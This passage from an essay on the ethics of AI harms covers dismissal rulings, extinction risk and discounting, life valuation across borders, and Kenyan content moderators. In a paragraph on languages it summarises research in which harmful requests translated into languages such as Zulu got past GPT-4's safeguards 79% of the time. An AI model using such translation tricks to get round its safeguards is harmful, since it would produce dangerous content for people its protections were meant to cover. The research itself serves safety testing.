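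The duty falls mainly on the state. CESCR expects governments to help people find work, for example through vocational education plans, and to protect them from unfair dismissal. This complicates the human-rights ranking of case C. Even if every employer acted lawfully, a government that made no effort to help 200,000 people find new work might violate their rights, though the violation would be its failure to help and not the automation itself.

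Convention 158 of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, sets more specific duties for employers. Under this 1982 treaty, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the "operational requirements" of the business. Replacing a worker with cheaper software could well count as an operational requirement. Employers must also notify the authorities when they plan dismissals for economic, technological or similar reasons. About 35 countries have ratified the convention, including France, Spain and Australia, but China, Italy and the United States have not.

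### Court rulings on AI and dismissal

China's courts have protected workers more strongly than the convention seems to require. In the Hangzhou case, the court noted that the company had not cited "business downsizing or operational difficulties", according to Fortune (2026). The court suggested that companies retrain workers or offer them reasonable new posts, according to Caixin Global (2026). In the Beijing dispute, a man called Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009, lost his job after the company switched to AI. The arbitrators and then two courts ruled for him, according to L&E Global (2026).

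In May 2024, a Spanish translation company dismissed an employee who had worked there since 2007, after customers had started to use machine translation instead of its services. L&E Global's *Spain* describes falling sales and mounting losses, and the High Court of Justice of Castile and León upheld the dismissal in September 2025. According to the law firm Garrigues, AI can justify a dismissal in Spain if the employer proves that AI has had a real economic effect.

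AI played only a small part in an Italian ruling from the same year that became known as a victory for employers who replace people with AI. The Tribunale di Roma (2025) heard the case of a graphic designer who had lost her job at a cybersecurity company in May 2023. The company had run out of investors, was facing eviction for unpaid rent and had let many other people go. Her manager took over her remaining work with the help of AI tools. The judge held that an employer's interest in cutting a job it no longer needs outweighs the worker's interest in keeping it, provided that the need to cut the job is real and caused the dismissal, and that the company has no other suitable job to offer. The designer found a new job nine months later.

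An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents nevertheless calls her dismissal a "realized harm" and files it under violations of labour rights (OECD's *Italian Court Rules AI-Driven Employee Dismissal Lawful* (2026)). The entry's text is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. "Harm" is a reasonable description, since she lost months of pay, but "violation" is harder to defend after a judge found that the company had respected her rights.

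The Hangzhou and Rome courts may disagree less than their verdicts suggest. MediaLaws' *AI-Driven Dismissal* argues that neither court accepted AI as a sufficient reason for dismissal, and that the outcomes differed because the Hangzhou company was choosing to save money while the Rome company was collapsing. But under the Hangzhou ruling the company has to bear the cost of new technology, while under the Rome ruling the worker does, unless the company has another suitable post.

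Employers can also lose a case because of how they carry out a dismissal. In the Australian case that Information Age reports, a crane company made a contracts administrator redundant partly because AI could do some of the work. The company had in effect already decided by the time it held its one meeting, which lasted at most 30 minutes. It also turned the worker down for a vacant job that the Fair Work Commission thought was suitable. The commission found the dismissal unfair and awarded almost $18,000, or about six weeks' pay.

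Such sums are small compared with the losses in the American studies. The Guangzhou designer had already received 41,000 yuan in severance pay, and the court added 35,000 yuan ($5,200), according to Michigan Public. In practice, a right against unfair dismissal often works like a price, which a company can pay if the savings are large enough. Many workers may not get even this compensation. Friedman, the labour scholar, doubts that the Chinese state has the capacity or interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

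Dismissal law also doesn't protect people whom companies never hire. If AI mainly reduces openings for beginners, as the American payroll records suggest, the people who lose most have no contract to enforce. Michigan Public reports that nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June 2026, though this is partly due to a weak economy. A graduate who would have got a job without AI is worse off by the standard definition of harm, but it is hard to name anyone who owed them that job. Strict dismissal rules could even leave graduates worse off, if companies that can't replace their current staff save money by not recruiting.

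### Is a job worth more than its pay?

If the winners in case C compensated the workers in full, some workers would have their old income but no job. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) argue that these workers would still be missing something, because work also gives people a chance to become good at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and win recognition. Paid work takes up so much of most people's time that they have few other chances to get these goods.

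In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and were less active in clubs. They were also very poor, so the study can't show whether these changes came from losing the work or losing the wages.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and income in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The workers' mental wellbeing improved much more, and about two-thirds of them were willing to carry on for a while without pay. This is good evidence that work can matter apart from income, but people in a refugee camp have very little else to do.

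The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people could flourish without jobs, and many pensioners already find company and purpose in their families, hobbies or voluntary work. In a 2014 German study that gives this view some support, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though their daily lives hardly changed. Their earlier unhappiness seems to have come partly from being without a job at an age when others expected them to have one.

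If so, the loss might shrink in a society where few people worked, because nobody would look down on the unemployed. That hardly helps the workers in case C, because most of their neighbours still have jobs.

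## Why does human extinction top some lists and not others?

Extinction risk (case D) ranks first when harm is measured in dollars and on the UN's severity criteria. But it ranks third if one compares individual complaints before the event, and two published lists of human-rights risks leave it out. One reason the rankings differ is that extinction involves two losses, since everyone alive would die and future generations would never exist.

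In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar comparison to volunteers in 2019. Most gave the answer Parfit expected, but most agreed with Parfit when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. People may therefore rank extinction differently because they imagine different futures for humanity.

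The three conceptions differ in how they treat lives that never begin, but all three can count the deaths of living people. On the aggregate-welfare conception, case D is equivalent to 100,000 expected deaths. On the rights-based conception, each person has a right to life. The distributive conception can compare whole lives, and a five-year-old who died with everyone else would have had far less than an 80-year-old.

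### How much do future lives count?

The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), on the economics of extinction, explains the disagreement with a distinction from Parfit. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so an extra happy life is a gain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Someone who never exists can't be worse off, so only the deaths in an extinction count as harm.

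Both views have awkward consequences. On the total view, a billion people with 1 unit of wellbeing each is a better outcome than 5 million people with 100 units each, because the totals are 1 billion and 500 million. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing bad about creating a child whose life will be nothing but pain, because the child would not otherwise have existed. Many supporters of this view add that miserable lives make an outcome worse, but then they have to explain why happy lives don't make it better.

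Longtermists usually start from the total view or something close to it. Suppose the invented country is all of humanity and would last another million years if it avoided extinction, with 100 million people alive at any time, each living 100 years. That makes 1 trillion future lives. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 100 living people and 1 million future lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) use calculations of this kind to argue for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Some estimates are far larger, including one cited in the Australian lecture of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived.

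These numbers depend heavily on discounting. The lecture gives a standard formula for welfare over time, which in simplified form is:

total welfare = sum over all years of (discount factor × wellbeing × survival)

Survival is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, so extinction sets every later term to zero, while a recession lowers wellbeing for a few years. The discount factor determines how much those later terms would have counted. In the example, a million people are born each year, so the discounted number of future lives is roughly 1 million divided by the discount rate.

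| Yearly discount rate | Future lives, after discounting | Compared with the 100 million people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 trillion | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 10 times as many |
| 1% | 100 million | The same number |
| 5% | 20 million | A fifth as many |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, future lives hardly affect the decision. But the lecture points out that this rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and their descendants will probably be richer, but neither reason implies that a later death matters less.

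A better reason to count fewer future lives is that something else may end humanity first. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the coming century. If humanity faced a 1 in 6 risk of extinction every century, the country could expect only about 500 million future lives instead of 1 trillion. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that pessimism about risk can weaken the longtermist case in this way. To keep the larger number, longtermists must also argue that the danger will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or two, which may turn out to be true.

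Case D ranks first in dollars even when only living people are counted. Counting future lives matters more when the risk is very small. With only living people counted, case D ranks above the privacy loss in case B unless the probability of case D is below about 1 in 4 million. If all 1 trillion future lives count as much as living people, that threshold falls to about 1 in 40 billion.

### Tiny probabilities, large sacrifices and unknown effects

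This sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a common objection to longtermism. In the example, a donation with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save an average of 1,000 future lives. A donor would then have to prefer that donation to saving 900 people for certain, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. But if donors ignored every tiny chance, they could leave a larger risk in place. A million donors who could each cut the risk by one in a billion would together remove the whole danger in case D, but each would have a reason not to donate.

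The objection is weaker against taking AI risk seriously in general, because many researchers put the risk at several per cent. It is stronger against spending on a particular project that would barely change that risk. Curran argues against such spending for a different reason. She objects to adding up many people's small chances, even when the total is large.

Longtermism could also require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million future lives, a government could justify letting almost a million of its 100 million citizens die to achieve it. Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis for this reason, but think longtermists could still persuade voters to pay for projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Some longtermists instead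 limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future by giving living people rights that a larger total of welfare can't override.

Another objection is that nobody can foresee an action's effects over thousands of years. Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, because a species that has died out stays extinct. It is much harder to know which policies would prevent extinction. The Australian lecture describes a 2026 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which new technology adds to the danger but also provides money and tools for protection. Slowing AI could therefore make extinction more or less likely, depending on which effect is larger. It also isn't certain that a long future would be good. The lecture cites O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment. If so, total welfare, counting animals, may depend on whether future people help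 them.

### Can people who never exist have rights?

The rights-based conception is hard to apply even to future people who will exist. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, and large policies change when people meet and have children. Suppose a government rushes AI development and leaves the country poor and dangerous 200 years later. Under a slower policy, different people would have been born. If those who are born have lives worth living, the rushed policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The usual definition of harm fails here too, because it compares people's welfare with what it would otherwise have been, and these people would otherwise not have existed.

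James Woodward replied in 1986 that an act can violate people's rights without leaving them worse off overall. In one of his examples, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. In the same way, future people could have a right to safe water or physical security even if they owe their existence to the policy that violates it. Parfit thought that people who were glad to be alive might waive such a right. But they can't waive it in advance, and people can be glad to be alive and still object to how others have treated them.

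*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) goes further and says that international law already entitles future people to human rights. The principles are not a treaty. Human-rights experts signed them, and the drafters acknowledge that the principles develop existing standards as well as restating them. The principles treat discounting future lives as discrimination, which would rule out every row of the table except the first. They also list developing AI systems that threaten future people's rights as a violation. Under the principles, anyone who wants to continue a dangerous activity has to show that it is safe, and this burden grows with the scale, scope and irremediability of the threat, the same criteria that define severity for businesses.

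Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, answer Parfit by describing future people as groups. People today can owe something to the residents of Mumbai in 2180, whoever they turn out to be. This answer works well if the city is poor or polluted by then, but if humanity is extinct, there are no residents to whom anyone could have owed anything.

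The principles define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". Under a literal reading, a developer who makes future people's lives miserable violates their rights, but one who prevents them from existing does not. The drafters can't have wanted that result. Basson and colleagues warn that some AI development may threaten human existence, and cite a UNESCO declaration that technological progress should not compromise "the preservation of the human and other species". But a duty to preserve a species isn't owed to any particular person, so it doesn't fit the usual idea of a claim.

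### What the right to life requires of governments

Living people clearly have a claim to protection. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed. Under that interpretation, governments must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. They must also control activities on their territory that directly and foreseeably affect lives abroad, which matters when a few countries host most of the leading AI developers.

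Unlike the majority in *TransUnion*, the committee doesn't require harm to have happened for a government to breach this duty. A government that ignored the danger in case D could therefore violate the right to life even if nobody died. However, the measures required must not place a disproportionate burden on the state, and the comment gives no formula for deciding how much is enough. The comment discusses nuclear and autonomous weapons but not extinction from AI.

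Climate law offers a more detailed model. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) responds to a UN General Assembly question about harm to present and future generations. *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (Winzer and Adolph, 2025) reports that the court found binding duties to prevent foreseeable climate harm, take precautions and regulate private companies. The court also treated a healthy environment as a precondition for other rights, including the right to life, according to Earth.Org's *ICJ Advisory Opinion*. The opinion interprets binding law but isn't legally binding itself.

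Some legal scholars apply similar reasoning to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life, together with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risks. That principle is roughly that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, agree that people have a right to state protection from catastrophic AI harms, and add that human extinction by AI would probably be a crime against humanity. But extinction would leave no court to try the crime, and an accidental extinction seems unlikely to qualify, because the crime requires a knowing attack on civilians.

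The main legal difficulty is whether the threat is "reasonably foreseeable". Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, but AI researchers have no comparable method for estimating the probability of extinction. Still, developers would find it awkward to call the danger unforeseeable, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement calling for action on "the risk of extinction from AI". Human-rights officials have started to discuss it too. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*).

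### Justice between generations

Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation owes the next just institutions and enough wealth to maintain them. The people who choose the rules don't know which generation they belong to, and in Rawls's later version they choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. His rule about the worst-off doesn't work across time because later generations can't send anything back to poorer earlier ones, so he needed a separate principle.

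Rawls's savings principle clearly prohibits leaving one's grandchildren a ruined country. It gives less guidance about having no grandchildren, because Rawls's choosers are people who live at some time, and nobody represents people who never live. The choosers would still have a strong reason to prohibit gambling with extinction, since any of them might belong to the generation that dies.

Distributive measures can make extinction look like an improvement. If everyone in the invented country died, there would be no gap between rich and poor, and nobody would live on less than $25,000 a year. Few egalitarians would welcome this extreme case of levelling down, but an assessor who recorded only income gaps would have no reason to put extinction on the list.

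### What is wrong with a painless extinction?

Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people live comfortably and die of old age. On the total view, this is still an enormous loss of future wellbeing. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the contractualist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that such an extinction needn't wrong anybody, because people who never exist can't reject a principle and the loss of civilisation doesn't by itself give any individual a complaint. In her view, extinction is wrong only because of the physical suffering, early death and distress it causes living people. If AI killed everyone, it would cause all three.

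Johann Frick argues instead in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, partly because of its capacity for art, science and moral thought. People can therefore have a reason to keep it going without having a reason to create as many happy people as possible. Similarly, the last speakers of a language may want it to survive without wanting as many speakers as possible. Frick's view explains why even the childless ending seems a loss, but it gives little help with rankings because it provides no way to measure that loss against a million lost jobs. It also implies that a small, flourishing population might preserve most of what matters.

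Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that living people need later generations more than they realise. He imagines someone who will live a normal life but knows that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after their death. Many activities would seem pointless, including cancer research, reforming institutions and perhaps writing books. On this argument, even a person-affecting view has to count some of the loss of the future, because it makes present lives worse.

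That part of the harm depends largely on people knowing what is coming. A sudden catastrophe would leave nobody time to despair. The researcher's work would still come to nothing, though, which is also a harm if people can be harmed by the failure of their projects. Another problem for Scheffler's argument is that most people know humanity will die out eventually and carry on anyway, perhaps because the end seems so far away.

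### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say people who worry about extinction take attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

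In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

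Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which every group thought more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not appear again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 American participants.

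This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who are the critics' main concern. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has fewer to check hiring software if it sends some to check advanced models. To test the critics' claim about politicians and funders, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary time.

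People who want the public to act on extinction risk may do better to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Their message test with 1,063 people supported the view that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigns about present harms could help build support for rules that also reduce extinction risk. For example, a law requiring outside tests of AI systems before release could cover both discrimination and loss of control. But a government with money for only one set of tests would still have to choose which of the two to test for.

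## Does it matter where in the world AI harms fall?

The four cases take place in one invented country, but real AI systems cross borders. An American company may pay Kenyans to label its training data, run the model in Ireland and sell it to call centres in the Philippines. The people who gain and the people who lose then live under different governments and have very different incomes. In a cost-benefit analysis, that difference in income can change how much a death counts.

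### A death at $85,000 and a death at $2,000

People can only pay for safety out of what they have, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is lower in poor countries. Few of these countries have estimates of their own. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, looked for research on 172 low- and middle-income countries and found 26 suitable studies, which covered only 15 of them. Analysts therefore usually take a rich country's figure and adjust it:

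VSL in the poorer country = VSL in the richer country × (poorer income ÷ richer income)^elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, a VSL of $10 million at an income of $85,000 becomes about $235,000 at an income of $2,000, so a death in the richer country counts about 42 times as much as one in the poorer country. Robinson and colleagues average the estimates they find plausible and get an elasticity of 1.5, which would lower the VSL in the poorer country to about $36,000.

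Within one country, the government has good reason to use the lower figure, because the higher one could make people buy safety they can't afford. Suppose the poorer country's government is considering a safety rule that would cost each person $100 and remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, the rule is worth $1,000 a person, ten times its cost. But people on $2,000 a year would pay only about $23.50 for it, because they need the other $76.50 for food, rent or medicine. With the lower VSL, the government would reject the rule.

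Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, argue that this reasoning works only if the people who benefit from a policy also bear its cost, or if someone compensates the losers. Neither is true when Americans burn fuel and people in Niger die from the heat, since no world tax authority exists to compensate them. The same applies when a rich country builds a dangerous AI system and a poor one suffers the harm. In these cases, the lower VSL reduces the estimated cost of endangering poor people without protecting their budgets.

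### Adding up deaths across borders

In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) valued deaths in developed countries at ten times those in developing ones. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and governments implicitly rejected the method in the summary they negotiated. Bressler and Heal point out that the United States and Britain don't apply it to their own citizens either, but use one average value for rich and poor alike.

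The IPCC's 2001 report describes a global version of that practice, which uses a single value of a statistical life (VSL), about €1 million, for every country. It also shows that using a single value is equivalent to applying equity weights. If the VSL is proportional to income and the weight is inversely proportional to income, their product is the same in every country. In the example, the weight is 42.5, and 42.5 × $235,000 is again about $10 million.

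| Method | A death at $2,000, compared with one at $85,000 |
|---|---|
| VSL with an elasticity of 1.5 | Less than 1/270 |
| VSL with an elasticity of 1 | About 1/42 |
| One global value | Equal |
| Elasticity of 1, equity weights with an exponent of 1 | Equal |
| Elasticity of 1, equity weights with an exponent of 1.3 | About 3 times as much |

The last row uses the exponent that British officials apply at home. That exponent is hard to defend here, since it makes a poor person's death count as worse than a rich person's only because the weights rise faster than the VSL drops as income falls.

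Using one value for deaths but ordinary dollars for everything else is inconsistent, and Bressler and Heal prefer to weight all costs. Suppose the 200,000 workers in case C, the job loss, lived in a poorer country, where automation cut their pay from $4,000 to $2,000. Their combined loss would be $400 million instead of $4 billion, so the net gain would rise from $2 billion to $5.6 billion. But each worker would still lose half their income, so on the logarithmic scale their loss would be as large as before and would still outweigh the winners' gain.

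Geography matters just as much for catastrophes. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* starts from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose best forecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $8.4 billion if only American lives count, at $7 million each, and $216.9 billion if every life worldwide counts at the same value. Valuing foreign lives in proportion to income would give about $34 billion, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output.

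### Data work in Nairobi

AI developers and social media companies often hire people through contractors in poorer countries to label training data and remove violent or abusive posts. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one such contractor, Sama, a San Francisco company that supplied most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from Nairobi. Sama also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work and that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

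That year 185 moderators sued Meta, which owns Facebook, and its contractors. A Nairobi psychiatrist later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The figure shows that many people were badly hurt, but not how common the disorder is among moderators, because those assessed had volunteered as part of the lawsuit. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

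*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that former moderators were still in dispute with Meta in November 2026. A central question is whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, an African human-rights organisation, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama. That is more than $900,000 each, far above the value of a statistical life (VSL) of $235,000 in the example.

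A job can leave someone better paid and still injure them. A defender of outsourcing could say that the workers took these jobs because their alternatives were worse, and losing the work can hurt. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). But on the rights-based conception, the employer may still have owed its moderators counselling and a warning about what they would see, whatever it paid them.

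### Languages, water and electricity

People who speak less-used languages often get a worse and less safe product. At its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85.5% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test in English but 62% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers. The same year, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. At least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% for the English originals. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so these gaps may be smaller now.

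Language can also affect the price of using AI. Companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Speakers of the costlier language may pay more for worse answers, and they are often poorer.

The burdens of data centres follow a different pattern, because many of the largest are in rich countries. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all metered electricity in 2024. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Poorer places face the same problem with less money to solve it. Google planned a data centre in Santiago, Chile, during a long drought. In 2024, a court ordered a review of its effect on the local aquifer, and the company then said it would start again with an air-cooled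 design.

*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), shows data centres' water use doubling by 2030 and their electricity use nearly tripling. The International Energy Agency's newer projection is that electricity use will double (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). These totals don't show where water or power is scarce. Using a million litres of water a day can strain a town that already rations it, though the same use matters little beside a large river, so an assessor has to compare each data centre's demand with the local supply.

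### Who gets the gains?

AI has spread quickly but unevenly. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. In some rich countries two-thirds of people use AI tools, while in many poor ones only about 5% do. UNDP warns that AI could end a period of about 50 years in which many poorer countries were catching up.

Schellekens describes two gaps between richer and poorer countries. The first is in capability, because countries need electricity, internet access and skills before AI can raise their output. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers can use basic spreadsheet functions. The second is in vulnerability, because countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines have less money than rich countries to retrain displaced workers. Schellekens also puts the productivity gain from AI at 3–5% in finance but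 less than 1% in agriculture, which employs much of the workforce in poor countries.

Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025). They estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. They think better preparation would narrow the difference but probably not close it. Poor countries are also less exposed to the losses. An earlier IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but 26% in low-income ones.

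Small differences in growth add up. Suppose the countries with incomes of $85,000 and $2,000 would both grow by 2% a year without AI, and AI adds two percentage points to growth in the richer one only. After 20 years, the richer country's income is about 63 times the poorer one's, up from 42.5 times. If the value of a statistical life stays proportional to income, a death in the poorer country then counts about one sixty-third as much as a death in the richer one.

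If AI makes a rich country richer and leaves people in a poorer one no worse off than they would have been without it, it is debatable whether the poorer country has been harmed. Harm usually means being made worse off, and by that definition it has not. An egalitarian would still object to the wider gap, and a prioritarian would regret that the gains went to the people who needed them least. If AI also takes over the call-centre and clerical work that poorer countries sell abroad, their people would lose income they would otherwise have had, which is a harm by the usual definition.

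### Does justice stop at the border?

Philosophers disagree about whether inequality between countries can be unjust in the same way as inequality within a country. Cosmopolitans think principles of justice apply to everyone in the world. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that trade and investment had already made the world a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's rule about the worst-off should apply worldwide.

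Rawls himself rejected this in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought rich societies must help poor ones until they can run decent institutions, but needn't keep sharing wealth after that. He imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves while the other prefers more leisure, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to help the second. The example fits a country that could have invested in AI and chose not to, but it fits badly for countries whose schools have no electricity. Rawls could reply that his duty of assistance covers many of those countries.

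Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces those laws on them and claims to act in their name. No world government does this. Nagel still thought that everyone has basic human rights and that people everywhere should relieve extreme need.

Whether AI supply chains are institutions that call for justice therefore depends on the test. They easily pass Beitz's, since one model may depend on Taiwanese chips, Kenyan labels and text from every continent. But they fail Nagel's, because Meta doesn't make laws in a Nairobi moderator's name and the moderator can resign. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argued in 2006 for a middle ground, in which organisations with lasting power over people owe them more than charity but less than equality. This view fits AI supply chains best. A company that sets the pace, content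 and budget of someone's work has a duty to make that work safe and to listen to complaints, but it is much less clear that it has a duty to equalise incomes between Kenya and California.

Thomas Pogge's argument does not depend on such a test. He argues that rich countries actively harm the poor by imposing unfair global rules, and even Nagel accepts a duty not to do harm. The difficulty is the baseline, because Pogge compares poor people's lives with what they would be under fairer rules, not with what they would be without trade. A labeller on $2 an hour may be better off than if OpenAI had never sent work to Kenya, yet worse off than under rules that guaranteed sick pay and medical care.

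The dispute matters less for the most serious harms. Cosmopolitans and their critics can agree that nobody may traumatise foreign workers or expose other countries to the extinction risk in case D. They disagree mainly about whether people who played no part in AI's success are entitled to a share of it.

### What a company's home state must do

Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even where local law is weak. But according to the official commentary, international law does not generally require governments to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it lets them do so if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights went further in 2017, when it told states to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. However, its interpretations aren't binding, and the United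 States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never ratified the treaty that the committee monitors.

European law only partly addresses AI harms outside the EU. The AI Act bans some systems, including most software that reads workers' emotions, but the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) notes that companies may still export banned systems and calls this a double standard. A separate EU directive will require very large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers. Before the directive took effect, legislators narrowed it, dropped a common EU rule on liability and delayed compliance until 2029.

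American courts offer foreign victims little recourse. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six men from Mali said they had been enslaved as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast that supplied the company. The Supreme Court ruled that general business decisions at an American headquarters were not enough to bring the case under the federal law the men relied on.

Victims may therefore have to sue where the harm happened or where the company did the relevant work. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gunmen murdered one petitioner's father during the war after Facebook posts singled him out. Meta argued that it isn't registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send disputes to American courts. The High Court took the case anyway because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it in December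 2022 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The court was due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November 2026.

Meta says Sama stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the filing. If the petitioners had waited until then, Meta would have had a stronger argument that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the case. Host governments may also be reluctant to help. Gathimba thinks Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants the outsourcing jobs.

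## Can the capabilities approach connect rights with welfare?

A person's income doesn't show what they can do with it, so the capabilities approach measures people's real opportunities, such as the chance to stay healthy, get an education or take part in politics. Its supporters hope it can account for both rights and welfare, because it can set a minimum that everyone is owed and also measure how far above or below that minimum people are.

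### One AI tutor, three pupils

The capabilities approach distinguishes between what people have, what they do and what they could do. A resource is something a person can use, such as money or software. A functioning is something the person does or is, such as reading or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2005) compares a starving famine victim with Gandhi, who also went hungry when he fasted in protest against British rule but could have eaten.

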